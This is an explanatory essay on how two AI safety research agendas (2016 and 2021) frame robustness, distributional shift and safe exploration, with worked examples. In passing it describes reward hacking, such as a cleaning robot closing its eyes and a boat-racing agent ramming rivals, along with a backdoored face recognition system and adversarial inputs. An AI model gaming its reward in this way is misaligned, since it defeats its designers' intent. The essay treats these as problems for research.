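# How the framing of robustness changed between the 2016 and 2021 machine learning safety agendas

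## The two research agendas and their terms

Machine learning safety is the study of how to keep machine learning systems from causing harm. These systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and their developers often cannot predict what they will do in a new situation. Two papers have served the field as lists of open problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five problems that can lead to accidents. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) revised and expanded that list and sorted it into four categories: Robustness, Monitoring, Alignment and Systemic Safety.

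In everyday use, robustness is the ability to keep working under bad conditions. In the 2016 agenda, the word appears in the name of one of five problems, which concerns inputs unlike the data a system learned from. In the 2021 agenda, Robustness is a whole category that covers rare extreme events and deliberate attacks. The 2016 paper had included attacks as a related topic at the end. The 2021 agenda puts the task of noticing unfamiliar inputs under Monitoring and has no heading for safe exploration, another of the five 2016 problems.

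### How the systems learn

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. The developers then measure the model on test data, which are examples they held back. A model that has only memorised its training data will fail this test. But the test data usually resemble the training data, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would perform on a different kind of data.

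In supervised learning, every training example comes with the right answer. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or as ordinary mail. A model that sorts inputs into classes, as this filter does, is a classifier.

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts, such as the controller of a robot) learns from a number called a reward rather than from correct answers. The training algorithm makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. Amodei and colleagues illustrate most of their problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, whose designers might reward it for every mess it removes.

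The robot cannot know which actions work well until it has tried some of them, so it has to explore, which means taking actions that do not look best in order to learn from the results. A commuter explores by trying an unfamiliar road to see whether it is quicker, and risks losing ten minutes, but a robot that picks its experiments at random exposes itself and the people near it to much greater risks.

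### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016)

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out on 21 June 2016, and a revised version followed on 25 July. Its six authors worked at Google Brain (then Google's deep learning research group), OpenAI, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. The Google Brain researchers led the work.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written to turn a largely speculative debate into ordinary research. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that the concerns needed grounding in real machine learning research. He described the five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. The intended readers were machine learning researchers, many of whom, according to OpenAI's *Concrete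 AI safety problems* (2016), had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Amodei and colleagues responded by proposing experiments for each problem that a research group could start on, such as a toy world with a block to move and many vases in the way.

All five problems concern accidents, by which the authors mean "unintended and harmful behavior" that can arise when people design a real AI system badly. They group the problems by where the trouble starts. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight deals with an objective that is right but too expensive to check often. The remaining two, safe exploration and distributional shift, concern what happens during learning. With the cleaning robot as the example, the five are:

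- **Avoiding negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nothing in its objective mentions vases.
- **Avoiding reward hacking.** The robot scores well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose. If its reward depends on seeing no messes, it can simply close its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight.** The best measure of the robot's work might be the opinion of a user who has inspected the office for hours. Nobody can supply that for every training step, so the robot has to learn from rare feedback and from cheap signs such as visible dirt.
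- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not find out by trial what a wet mop does in an electrical outlet.
- **Robustness to distributional change.** The robot has learned on a factory floor, and the harsh cleaning materials that worked there do damage in an office.

Distributional change, or distributional shift, is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The move from factory to office is one example, and the move from clean recordings to noisy ones for a speech recogniser is another. Researchers call an input from outside the range of the training data out-of-distribution.

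Robustness to such a shift already had two parts in 2016. In its announcement, OpenAI asked whether systems could be robust to changes in the data "or at least fail gracefully", and gave the example of an image classifier that shows appropriate uncertainty about a new kind of picture. Such a classifier may still get the picture wrong, but it must not do so with full confidence. Amodei and colleagues included both parts, good performance and awareness of bad performance, in their formal statement of the problem.

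People who already worried about AI risk welcomed the paper. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, a note for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called it "a milestone in setting concrete research objectives". Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it as a guide to the research that his grant-making organisation, Open Philanthropy, would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, so his praise is poor evidence of what outsiders thought, though it is better evidence that money was available for work on these five problems.

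### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021)

Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI published the second agenda on 28 September 2021. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 agenda. The four present their work as its successor, "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" written with five years of hindsight. By ML safety research they mean technical work that helps people gain more from using machine learning, and they stress "long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from events that are individually rare but very harmful.

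Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons for starting safety work early. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, in which Frola and Miller estimated that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety are made early in its development. That report concerns aircraft, so the figure applies to machine learning only by analogy. Another reason is competition. They give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with rivals, and which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. They also argue that software engineering practices will not be enough, because a model's behaviour is determined by numbers that nobody can read as instructions or fix with a short patch.

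"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" was written mainly for technical machine learning researchers, and this shaped its wording. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, Hendrycks said he wanted more than a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety. He thought an agenda about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) would never attract that many. The paper therefore avoids the abbreviation "AGI" and either leaves risks to human survival implicit or calls them "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks later co-wrote a post stating more bluntly that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper's silence on a topic is thus only weak evidence that its authors thought the topic unimportant.

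Hendrycks also reported in the newsletter that he had begun collecting material about five years earlier, and that reorienting took around a year after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. The 2016 agenda concentrates on reinforcement learning agents, while the 2021 agenda gives equal space to models that classify images or write text, because most researchers worked on those.

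The four categories contain twelve problems in all:

| Category | Aim | One of its problems, by example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and Black Swans (rare, extreme events outside prior experience) | A self-driving car meets a stop sign on somebody's shirt |
| Monitoring | Tools that help people spot hazards, misuse and unexpected abilities | A face recognition system hides a backdoor, and opens the gate to anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery |
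| Alignment | Models that represent human values and pursue them safely | An agent in a boat-racing game gets a high score by going the wrong way and ramming other boats |
| Systemic Safety | Machine learning as a means against wider risks to how people handle these systems | A model finds and patches insecure code |

The boat race is an example of what the 2016 agenda calls reward hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues call it proxy gaming, because the agent exploits a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for what its designers wanted.

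Several terms that were minor in 2016 became central in 2021. One is "adversarial example", which means an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model makes a mistake. Someone trying to get a copyrighted picture past an automatic filter, for example, might change its pixels slightly and then rotate it. The altered picture is unlike the training data, so one could also call it a distributional shift. But a shift such as noise in a recording arises by chance and may or may not cause an error, whereas the person with the picture keeps altering it until the filter fails, so even a filter with a low average error rate may not stop them.

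Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, when a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day can be well calibrated but useless for planning. Still, calibration lets a model's operators know when to rely on it and when to overrule it, provided that the model stays calibrated on inputs unlike the training data, which Hendrycks and colleagues call the greater challenge.

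Anomaly detection means flagging inputs or behaviour unlike anything seen before, so that a person or a fail-safe can act. Banks do this when they phone a customer about a purchase in a country she has never visited. Models did it badly in 2021. In *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a short summary of the agenda, Hendrycks (2021) showed a classifier an image from outside the classes it had learned, and the classifier still assigned it to one of them with high confidence. The 2016 agenda places this failure under robustness, while the 2021 agenda places both calibration and anomaly detection under Monitoring.

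Beneath the new categories lies a different basic term. Where the 2016 agenda speaks of accidents, the 2021 agenda speaks of hazards, and a hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm. An attacker is a hazard, though hardly an accident. In an appendix Hendrycks and colleagues describe risk as a product:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* illustrates its research areas with the example of a wet floor. Systemic Safety is like a fan that dries the floor faster, which makes the hazard less common. Monitoring is like a warning sign, which reduces exposure to the hazard. Robustness is like the physical strength that makes a young adult less likely than a frail old person to break a hip after slipping on the same floor. Alignment has no counterpart in the example because it concerns hazards that come from the model itself.

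### Versions of the 2021 paper

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 agenda, has five versions. The submission history on its listing page dates them 28 September, 30 October and 25 December 2021, and 29 April and 16 June 2022. Quotations from the agenda in the following sections come from the fifth version.

The choice of version matters mainly for two of the categories. The fourth category, Systemic Safety, was called External Safety in the first versions and in Hendrycks's newsletter comment. Alignment kept its name, but its short definition varied. It is "steering ML systems" in Hendrycks's October 2021 summary and in the fifth version, but "reducing inherent model hazards" in the abstract on the listing page, which still has the fourth version's wording. That abstract defines Systemic Safety as "reducing systemic hazards", while the fifth version has "reducing deployment hazards".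 Robustness is "withstanding hazards" in all three texts.

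## 2016: Distributional shift as errors a model does not notice

The 2016 agenda introduces its fifth problem, distributional shift, with a human example. Someone who flies a plane or looks after children for the first time will make mistakes. Amodei and colleagues focus on the skill of recognising that one's usual habits may not apply, which they call rare even in people. Some of them had trained speech recognisers that lacked this skill. After learning from clean recordings, the systems transcribed noisy ones very badly but with high confidence.

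### The setup and the two-part goal

The agenda writes p0 for the distribution of the training data and p* for the distribution of the data that the model receives in use. Each distribution specifies how often each input x occurs and which answers y go with it. A developer usually has many labelled examples from p0. From p* she has inputs but few or no correct answers for them, so she cannot simply count the model's errors. The goal is that the model "performs reasonably" on p*, meaning that it often does well and can detect when it does badly, ideally then acting cautiously or asking a person for help.

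A model can recognize unfamiliar inputs without performing well on them, and the reverse is also possible. A medical classifier that refers every unfamiliar scan to a doctor may be of little use, but it is fairly safe. A classifier that is right on 95% of unfamiliar scans and just as confident when it is wrong is more useful, but its errors are harder to catch.

Most of the agenda's examples are of confident errors. A classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection. An agent that manages a power grid wrongly concludes that a region is short of electricity and, confident that an overload is unlikely, sends more power and overloads the grid. Amodei and colleagues add that a safety check can fail in the same way if it is itself a trained model. A robot that uses its own vision system to check whether the route is clear gets no protection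 when the surroundings are unlike anything in the training data. In their overview, they single out "silent and unpredictable bad decisions" as the thing to avoid.

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

If a developer has no labels from p*, she needs some assumption that connects it to p0. A common one is covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not:

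p0(y | x) = p*(y | x)

Under covariate shift, the cleaning robot would meet a different mix of floors, but a floor that looks a certain way would still need the same treatment. The developer can then reuse her old labelled cases by weighting each one by p*(x)/p0(x), the ratio of how common that input is in use to how common it was in training. This is called importance weighting. She can use the weighted cases to estimate how well the model performs in use and to retrain it.

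Suppose the robot's developers have 1,000 labelled cases, 900 from offices and 100 from factories, and the robot will spend 10% of its time in offices and 90% in factories. Each office case gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each factory case gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the robot chooses the wrong cleaning method in 2% of office cases and 40% of factory cases, the plain average error rate is 5.8%. The weighted average is 36.2%, which is the rate the developers should expect in use.

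This correction makes the estimate less precise, because nine-tenths of it now depends on 100 cases. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. As Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, explain it, this is the number of cases drawn directly from the target distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

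For the robot that is 1,000² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81), or about 123. The labelled data have lost almost nine-tenths of their value, but 123 cases are still enough for a rough estimate. The result gets much worse as factory cases become rarer in training:

| Training cases | Office weight | Factory weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 office, 100 factory | 1/9 | 9 | about 123 |
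| 999 office, 1 factory | about 0.1 | 900 | about 1.2 |
| 1,000 office, no factory | 0.1 | undefined (division by zero) | 1,000 by the formula, but meaningless |

With a single factory case, the estimated error rate is about 90% if the robot got that case wrong and about 0.2% if it got it right. With no factory case, the method fails altogether, because every input that can occur in the target distribution must have some chance of occurring in the sample. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) states this condition and also warns that equal weights, which give the formula its best possible value, can arise in "catastrophic scenarios". In the last row of the table, which is one such scenario, all 1,000 office cases have the same weight and the effective sample size looks perfect, but the estimated error rate is 2% when the true rate is 36.2%.

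The same loss occurs when inputs are continuous measurements rather than two groups. Suppose one feature follows a bell curve in training, and in use the curve has the same shape but its centre has moved by d standard deviations. The average squared weight is then e^(d²), so 1,000 training cases are equivalent to about 368 after a shift of one standard deviation, 18 after two, and less than one after three. Independent features multiply the loss, so ten features that each shift by one standard deviation also leave less than one case. If the curve keeps its centre but its variance doubles, the average squared weight is infinite. This is what Amodei and colleagues mean when they write that the variance of the estimate is very large or even infinite unless p0 and p* are close together. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) says that the standard mathematical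 guarantees for importance weighting require a finite average squared weight, a condition that real data often do not meet. The approximate formula cannot reveal the problem because it never returns a value below 1, a limit that Elvira and colleagues call a major defect.

One remedy is to make the weights less extreme by raising them to a power below 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the trade-off between correcting the shift and limiting the variance. In the robot example, a power of one half turns the weights into 1/3 and 3 and raises the effective sample size from 123 to 360. But factory cases then make up only half of the reweighted sample instead of 90%, and the estimated error rate drops to 21%, which is far too low.

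Retraining on weighted cases has a separate problem in deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most of the progress in machine learning. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights matter early in training, but that their effect fades as long as the network can separate the training examples into their classes. Once a network gets every training case right, little error remains for a weight of 9 to multiply. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on artificial data and images, reached the same conclusion. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, report strong results on large datasets for newer methods that keep re-estimating the weights during training.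 These methods may solve the training problem, but a developer who has no factory cases still can't use weights to predict how her robot will behave in a factory.

A more basic weakness of the covariate shift assumption is that nobody can test it without labels from p*. For example, a grey factory floor might be concrete, which tolerates a harsh cleaner, while a grey office floor might be a softer material that does not. The two look the same to the robot's camera, so no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal that the right choice of cleaner has changed. Amodei and colleagues consider this especially bad for safety, because a method that depends on an untestable assumption can fail silently.

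### Well-specified, generative and partially specified models

Another approach keeps the covariate shift assumption but doesn't use weights. It requires a well-specified model family, meaning one that contains the true relation between inputs and answers. For example, if the true relation is a curve and the model is a straight line, the best line for one stretch of the curve fits the next stretch poorly. If the true relation is a straight line, the same line is best everywhere, and the only remaining question is whether there are enough data to find it.

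Amodei and colleagues conceded that real relations are usually more complicated than the model. They suggested using very flexible families of models, such as large neural networks, together with bootstrapping, in which a developer trains several copies of a network on random resamples of her data and treats disagreement between the copies as a sign of uncertainty. They did not know whether this would work on unfamiliar inputs. They also had a theoretical objection to relying on flexibility, which was that even if the family contained every possible computer program, a finite amount of data would let a learner choose only among programs up to a certain length, and the true relation might need a longer one.

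A generative model describes how inputs arise from answers, which allows other assumptions about what stays fixed. In a flu epidemic, for example, the share of patients with flu, p(y), rises while the symptoms of flu, p(x | y), stay the same. Developers can partly test this assumption by observing symptoms, without knowing diagnoses. If no mixture of the known diseases would produce the symptoms they see, the assumption is wrong. But a wrong description of the world harms the performance of generative models even more than that of ordinary classifiers. Researchers had seen this repeatedly in semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

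Amodei and colleagues therefore became interested in partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Their example is a version of linear regression:

y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v, where E[v | x] = 0

In this model, the answer y is a weighted sum of the input's features plus noise v, and the noise averages zero at every input. The noise can otherwise take any form, so it may be lopsided or much larger for some inputs than for others. Because it averages zero at every input, it is uncorrelated with each feature. That gives one equation per feature, which is normally enough to find the weights w*. The same weights give the smallest squared prediction error even if the distribution of the inputs x changes.

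Economists had developed many such tools, including the generalised method of moments and instrumental variables, but machine learning researchers had made little use of them. Amodei and colleagues call the approach potentially promising but leave open whether it can scale to complex tasks or will always be limited to simple situations and cautious predictions. The regression example gives some reason for doubt, because it still assumes that the answer is a weighted sum of known features, and nobody can write such a formula for recognising a pet in a photograph.

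### Unsupervised risk estimation

A developer who only wants to know how often her classifier is wrong may not need to model the world. She could instead estimate its average error on new, unlabeled data, a problem called unsupervised risk estimation that Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian had posed in 2010. This appealed to Amodei and colleagues because it might work even under very large shifts. When the new data look nothing like the old, accurate predictions may be impossible, but the method would only have to output a high error estimate.

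Estimating a model's accuracy without knowing the correct answers requires assumptions. Steinhardt and Liang (2016) propose one set in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, which appeared in the same month as the agenda and shares an author with it. They assume that each input splits into three "views" that are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. The model draws a separate signal from each view, and how often the three signals agree gives information about their accuracy.

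A simplified case with two classes shows how this works. Suppose three classifiers make independent errors and are equally reliable on both classes. Nobody knows their accuracies, but anyone can count how often they agree. Say that A and B agree on 74% of the new inputs, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Define each classifier's skill as twice its accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of the two skills, which gives:

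- skill of A × skill of B = 0.48
- skill of A × skill of C = 0.32
- skill of B × skill of C = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives 0.64 for the square of A's skill, so A's skill is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same steps give accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C. Two classifiers would give only one equation for two unknowns, and Steinhardt and Liang likewise find that two views are not enough for an exact estimate.

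The square root also has a negative solution, in which A is right only 10% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang illustrate this ambiguity with handwritten digits. If someone swapped the meanings of 0 and 1 after training, every prediction would be wrong, but the unlabelled images would look the same. Their method reports the most favourable matching of classes to labels, which is correct as long as the model is right more often than it is systematically reversed.

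They tested the method on images built to satisfy the three-view assumption. Each image combined three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 normal images, then darkened the test images by increasing amounts and estimated the model's error from 10,000 of them without labels. The estimates were accurate across the range. When they used the estimates to adapt the model, the adapted model did worse than the original under slight darkening but much better under heavy darkening.

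This confirms the mathematics but is little evidence that the method works on ordinary photographs, which do not come in three independent parts. Even the halves of a handwritten digit are not fully independent, because a person who draws the left half of a 4 in one style will draw the right half in the same style. Steinhardt and Liang extend the method to cover some such cases, but they call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. The general problem was still open ten years later. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) calls it "highly challenging" to estimate accuracy on unlabelled, shifted data, and describes the existing methods as mainly empirical rules of thumb. Most of them judge a model by its own outputs, which become less reliable when the data shifts.

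### Training on several distributions

A more practical approach is to train on many kinds of data and hope that the model also copes with new kinds. The agenda's evidence comes from *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper by Amodei and others on a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. The developers trained the English version on 11,940 hours of read and conversational speech from several collections, and added background noise to 40% of the recordings. They did not adapt it to the test conditions. On speech recorded in noisy places, its word error rate was 21.79%, against 67.94% for the previous system and 11.84% for human transcribers. On Indian-accented English, it made about half as many errors as the previous system and nearly matched the human transcribers.

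It is unclear how much of this came from the variety of the data, because the new system was also a larger and deeper network. The developers varied the amount of data separately by training one design on random samples of 120 to 12,000 hours, which kept the mixture of data the same. With more data, errors fell steeply on both ordinary and noisy speech, but the error rate on noisy speech stayed roughly 60% higher. The developers suspected that the number of different speakers, rooms and microphones mattered as much as the number of hours, but they did not have the labels to check.

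Amodei and colleagues argue that a model trained on varied data still needs to detect inputs that its training did not cover. They also recommend stress-testing such a model on data substantially different from all of its training sets, which researchers later did with dedicated benchmarks.

### Responding to an unfamiliar input

Detecting distributional shift only helps if the system then responds sensibly. The obvious response is to ask a person, but it may be unclear what to ask. A system that has produced a full transcript or a long plan needs to find the part it is unsure about, and in 2016 methods for doing so were at an early stage. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask.

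An agent could instead fall back on a conservative policy. One tool for this is reachability analysis, which calculates whether a system can still return to a safe state. As far as Amodei and colleagues knew, nobody had yet combined such methods with the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

Unlike a classifier, an agent can also gather more information when it is unsure. A robot that cannot make out an instruction in a noisy room can move closer to the speaker, and one that has trouble with an accent can practise listening to it. An agent unsure about a chemical reaction can try it first in a controlled setting. Reinforcement learning systems did little of this in 2016, perhaps because researchers trained them in simulated worlds too simple to reward it. The agenda calls this a "mostly unexplored challenge", and it is closely related to safe exploration, since gathering information can be dangerous.

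### Machine learning with contracts

Amodei and colleagues connect many of these methods through the software engineering idea of a contract. Under a contract, if a component's input meets certain conditions, its output will have certain properties. A sorting routine will put any list of numbers in order, and a programmer can use it without knowing how it works. In a 2015 lecture, the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou had posed the challenge of building learning systems with such contracts.

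Most machine learning systems have only an implicit contract that they will perform well if the data in use have the same distribution as the training data. This condition is hard to check and rarely true. When it fails, good performance is no longer guaranteed, and the system gives no sign that anything has changed. Amodei and colleagues want guarantees that hold under weaker conditions. A partially specified model needs the two distributions to match only in the aspects it specifies. A controller built with reachability analysis could guarantee that a known safe policy can always take over. Steinhardt and Liang also present their result as a contract, under which the true error will be close to the estimated error if the three-view assumption holds, however different the new data are.

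That last contract guarantees only an accurate warning, not good performance. The warning would still help someone decide whether to switch a system off. But the user has to know whether the three-view assumption holds, which for most data is no easier to establish than whether the distribution has changed.

### The proposed speech experiment

Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment on this problem using speech recognition. A group would train a state-of-the-art recogniser on a standard dataset (they cite a collection of Wall Street Journal speech), then run it on other test sets with noise and unfamiliar accents. The recogniser would succeed if its confidence were well calibrated on all of them and it lost no accuracy on the original data. Its transcripts of the other sets did not have to be good. A system that got half the words wrong could pass if its average confidence across all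 the words was about 50%.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says it would be more impressive to have a single method that could estimate, or at least bound, a model's performance on new data across many tasks. Besides speech, it mentions sentiment analysis and image recognition. It also suggests a harder version in which an agent has to understand speech as part of a larger task and decide how to act on its own estimate of its transcription errors.

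Recent speech recognisers pass some of this test. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) examines Whisper, an OpenAI model trained on a very large and varied collection of recordings. Whisper's confidence was reasonably reliable on clean and moderately noisy speech, although nobody had trained it for calibration. As the noise grew louder than the speech, accuracy began to fall quickly, but calibration held up until the noise became severe. At that point, 10–20% of the word fragments in the output were wrong despite a confidence above 70%. A correction by Huo and colleagues cut the calibration error by 58% in the noisiest range, but roughly doubled it where the noise was only slightly louder than the speech. They trained and tested the correction on the same type of artificial noise, so the result does not show that it would work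 on an unfamiliar kind.

Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, came closer to the 2016 design. They trained a recogniser on 360 hours of clean audiobooks and tested it on recordings volunteers made of themselves. The word error rate rose from 4.6% to 45.8%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy, measured on word fragments, rose from 1.75 to 15.99 percentage points. Their method for estimating confidence reduced the gap to 9.54 points, and they acknowledge that it fails when training and test conditions differ seriously. The gap fell to 2.26 points only after they trained the method on 20,000 labelled recordings from the new source, which a developer in the 2016 setup does not have.

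## 2016: Safe exploration as a core problem, adversaries at the edge

The 2016 agenda groups distributional shift with safe exploration, although a system can fail under distributional shift without exploring, as when a speech recogniser mishears an accent. Amodei and colleagues group the two because they sort their five problems by "where in the process things went wrong" when a system did something harmful that its designer did not intend.

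### The sorting rule

When the objective is wrong, as in negative side effects and reward hacking, the system does harm even with unlimited data and perfect learning. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may correctly predict that it is about to break a vase, but breaking the vase doesn't affect its reward. In scalable oversight, checks take too much time or money to do often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few of them and may do so badly.

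In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, and the system would behave correctly if its beliefs about the world were correct. Its beliefs are wrong because it had too little training data or badly chosen data, or because its model was too simple to capture the truth. The cleaning robot's reward may already include a large penalty for a short circuit, but the robot puts the wet mop in the electrical outlet because it has not learned that doing so causes a short circuit. A robot that uses a factory cleaner in an office may likewise have a good reward for clean, undamaged floors. In a conversation that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Amodei compared such systems to a child who presses a button on a stove. The child may be learning in the right way but does not yet know that the button lights a fire.

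This rule classifies harms by cause, so the same harm can belong to different problems. A robot might break a vase because its reward doesn't account for vases or because it has never seen one break, and the broken vase alone isn't enough to tell which problem to work on.

Distributional shift usually happens to a system, for instance when its owner moves it to a new building, whereas an exploring agent seeks out unfamiliar situations itself. Designers therefore have more control over exploration, because they can change how the agent chooses those situations.

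### Why ordinary exploration ignores danger

Epsilon-greedy, a common exploration method, makes the agent take the action that looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, one of which causes serious damage, and acts at random on 10% of its steps. Even if the damaging action never looks best, the chance of damage is 1% per step and about 63% over 100 steps.

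Other methods are optimistic. R-max, for example, treats any unexplored action as highly rewarding, so a robot that has never put a mop in an outlet would tend to try it. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated methods, which follow one exploratory plan over a longer period, could do even more harm. A helicopter that moves at random may wobble in place, while one that consistently tests a bad plan may fly a long way in the wrong direction.

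García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which the agenda relies on, describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". An agent that explores at random has to enter a bad state before it can label the state as bad. García and Fernández conclude that an agent in a high-risk environment can't completely avoid bad states without some knowledge from outside its own experience. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a little knowledge is often enough to avoid danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers could buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about them to see that the book is safer.

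Engineers often supplied the missing knowledge as a fixed rule. A helicopter's software, for example, might override the learned behaviour and make the helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. An agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation can fail in too many ways for anyone to write a rule against each. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that a general method would save engineering work even for the helicopter.

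Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. They describe six approaches to it, mainly summarising earlier research in the hope that others would combine it with recent advances in deep learning.

### Risk-sensitive criteria

Reinforcement learning normally maximises expected total reward, which is an average over everything that might happen. A rare disaster can almost disappear in that average. Suppose the cleaning robot finds a stain next to an outlet. A dry cloth reliably earns it 5 points. A wet mop cleans better and earns 10 points 99% of the time, but 1% of the time it causes a short circuit that costs 200 points. The mop's expected reward is

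0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−200) = 7.9

An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore use the mop. An agent with a worst-case criterion compares the worst result of each action, −200 for the mop and 5 for the cloth, and uses the cloth. Less extreme criteria can lead to the same choice:

| Criterion | Dry cloth | Wet mop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 5 | 7.9 | Mop |
| Worst possible reward | 5 | −200 | Cloth |
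| Average of the worst 5% of results | 5 | −32 | Cloth |
| Expected reward minus 0.01 × variance | 5 | about 3.5 | Cloth |

The average of the worst few per cent of results is known as conditional value at risk. It depends on the cut-off, so if the cut-off were the worst 50% instead of the worst 5%, the mop would score 5.8 and rank first again. Variance, as García and Fernández point out, penalises unexpectedly good results as much as unexpectedly bad ones. If the mop had a 1% chance of earning 220 points instead of losing 200, its variance would be the same.

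The worst-case criterion can make an agent too timid to be useful. Many ordinary actions have some conceivable disastrous result, and the criterion ignores how unlikely it is. García and Fernández describe a learning rule by Heger that works as follows:

new estimate = the smaller of (old estimate) and (reward + γ × best estimate in the next state)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimate for an action can fall but never rise, so one unlucky outcome can lower it permanently. When Gaskett tested this rule in a simulated world with a cliff and some randomness, the agent was so pessimistic that it never reached its goal. He then combined ordinary and worst-case learning. With equal weight on each, the agent was about as pessimistic but sometimes reached the goal.

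Heger's rule also shows why a cautious criterion is not enough. Since the estimates can only fall, they have to start high, so an action the agent has never tried will look attractive. The robot would still put the mop in the outlet until it had caused a short circuit. The table above assumes the robot already knows the odds, but a method that learns the probability of a crash from experience needs repeated crashes to learn from, as García and Fernández note.

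In 2016 nobody had tested these criteria with deep neural networks, though Amodei and colleagues expected some to work. Researchers soon tried, and *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) cites one deep learning method that optimised risk-sensitive measures but required much more computation.

### Demonstrations and simulators

Some of the missing knowledge can come from an expert. In apprenticeship learning, an agent imitates recordings of near-optimal behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, it works out from the recordings what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Either way, the agent begins with reasonable behaviour instead of random movements, and its designers can limit how far it departs from this baseline as it learns. García and Fernández report that the winner of a 2009 helicopter control competition started from neural networks that copied error-free teachers. The competition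 scored only performance after learning, but it penalised crashes so heavily that a winning method had to prevent most of them.

Expert demonstrations mostly show situations that experts get into. A good pilot rarely lets a helicopter tip steeply to one side, so the demonstrations may contain little about how to recover from it. A less skilled agent that gets into that position faces a distributional shift. An agent that stays close to the demonstrations may also never find a better method than the expert's.

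Simulation lets an agent make its mistakes where they do no damage. It was already common in robotics, but simulators leave things out, and Amodei and colleagues thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. They suggested that an agent could learn in simulation what danger looks like, then explore more cautiously in the real world. A harder case is a system that keeps learning after its release. Its developers have unlimited but imperfect simulated data on a proposed new behaviour, while their accurate real-world data comes from the old behaviour. How to combine the two to update the system safely was an open question.

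### Bounded exploration and trusted policies

Designers can also let an agent experiment freely within a safe region. A quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything, because a person or another program has time to rescue it. An agent with a model of its environment can check before each action whether it would leave that region.

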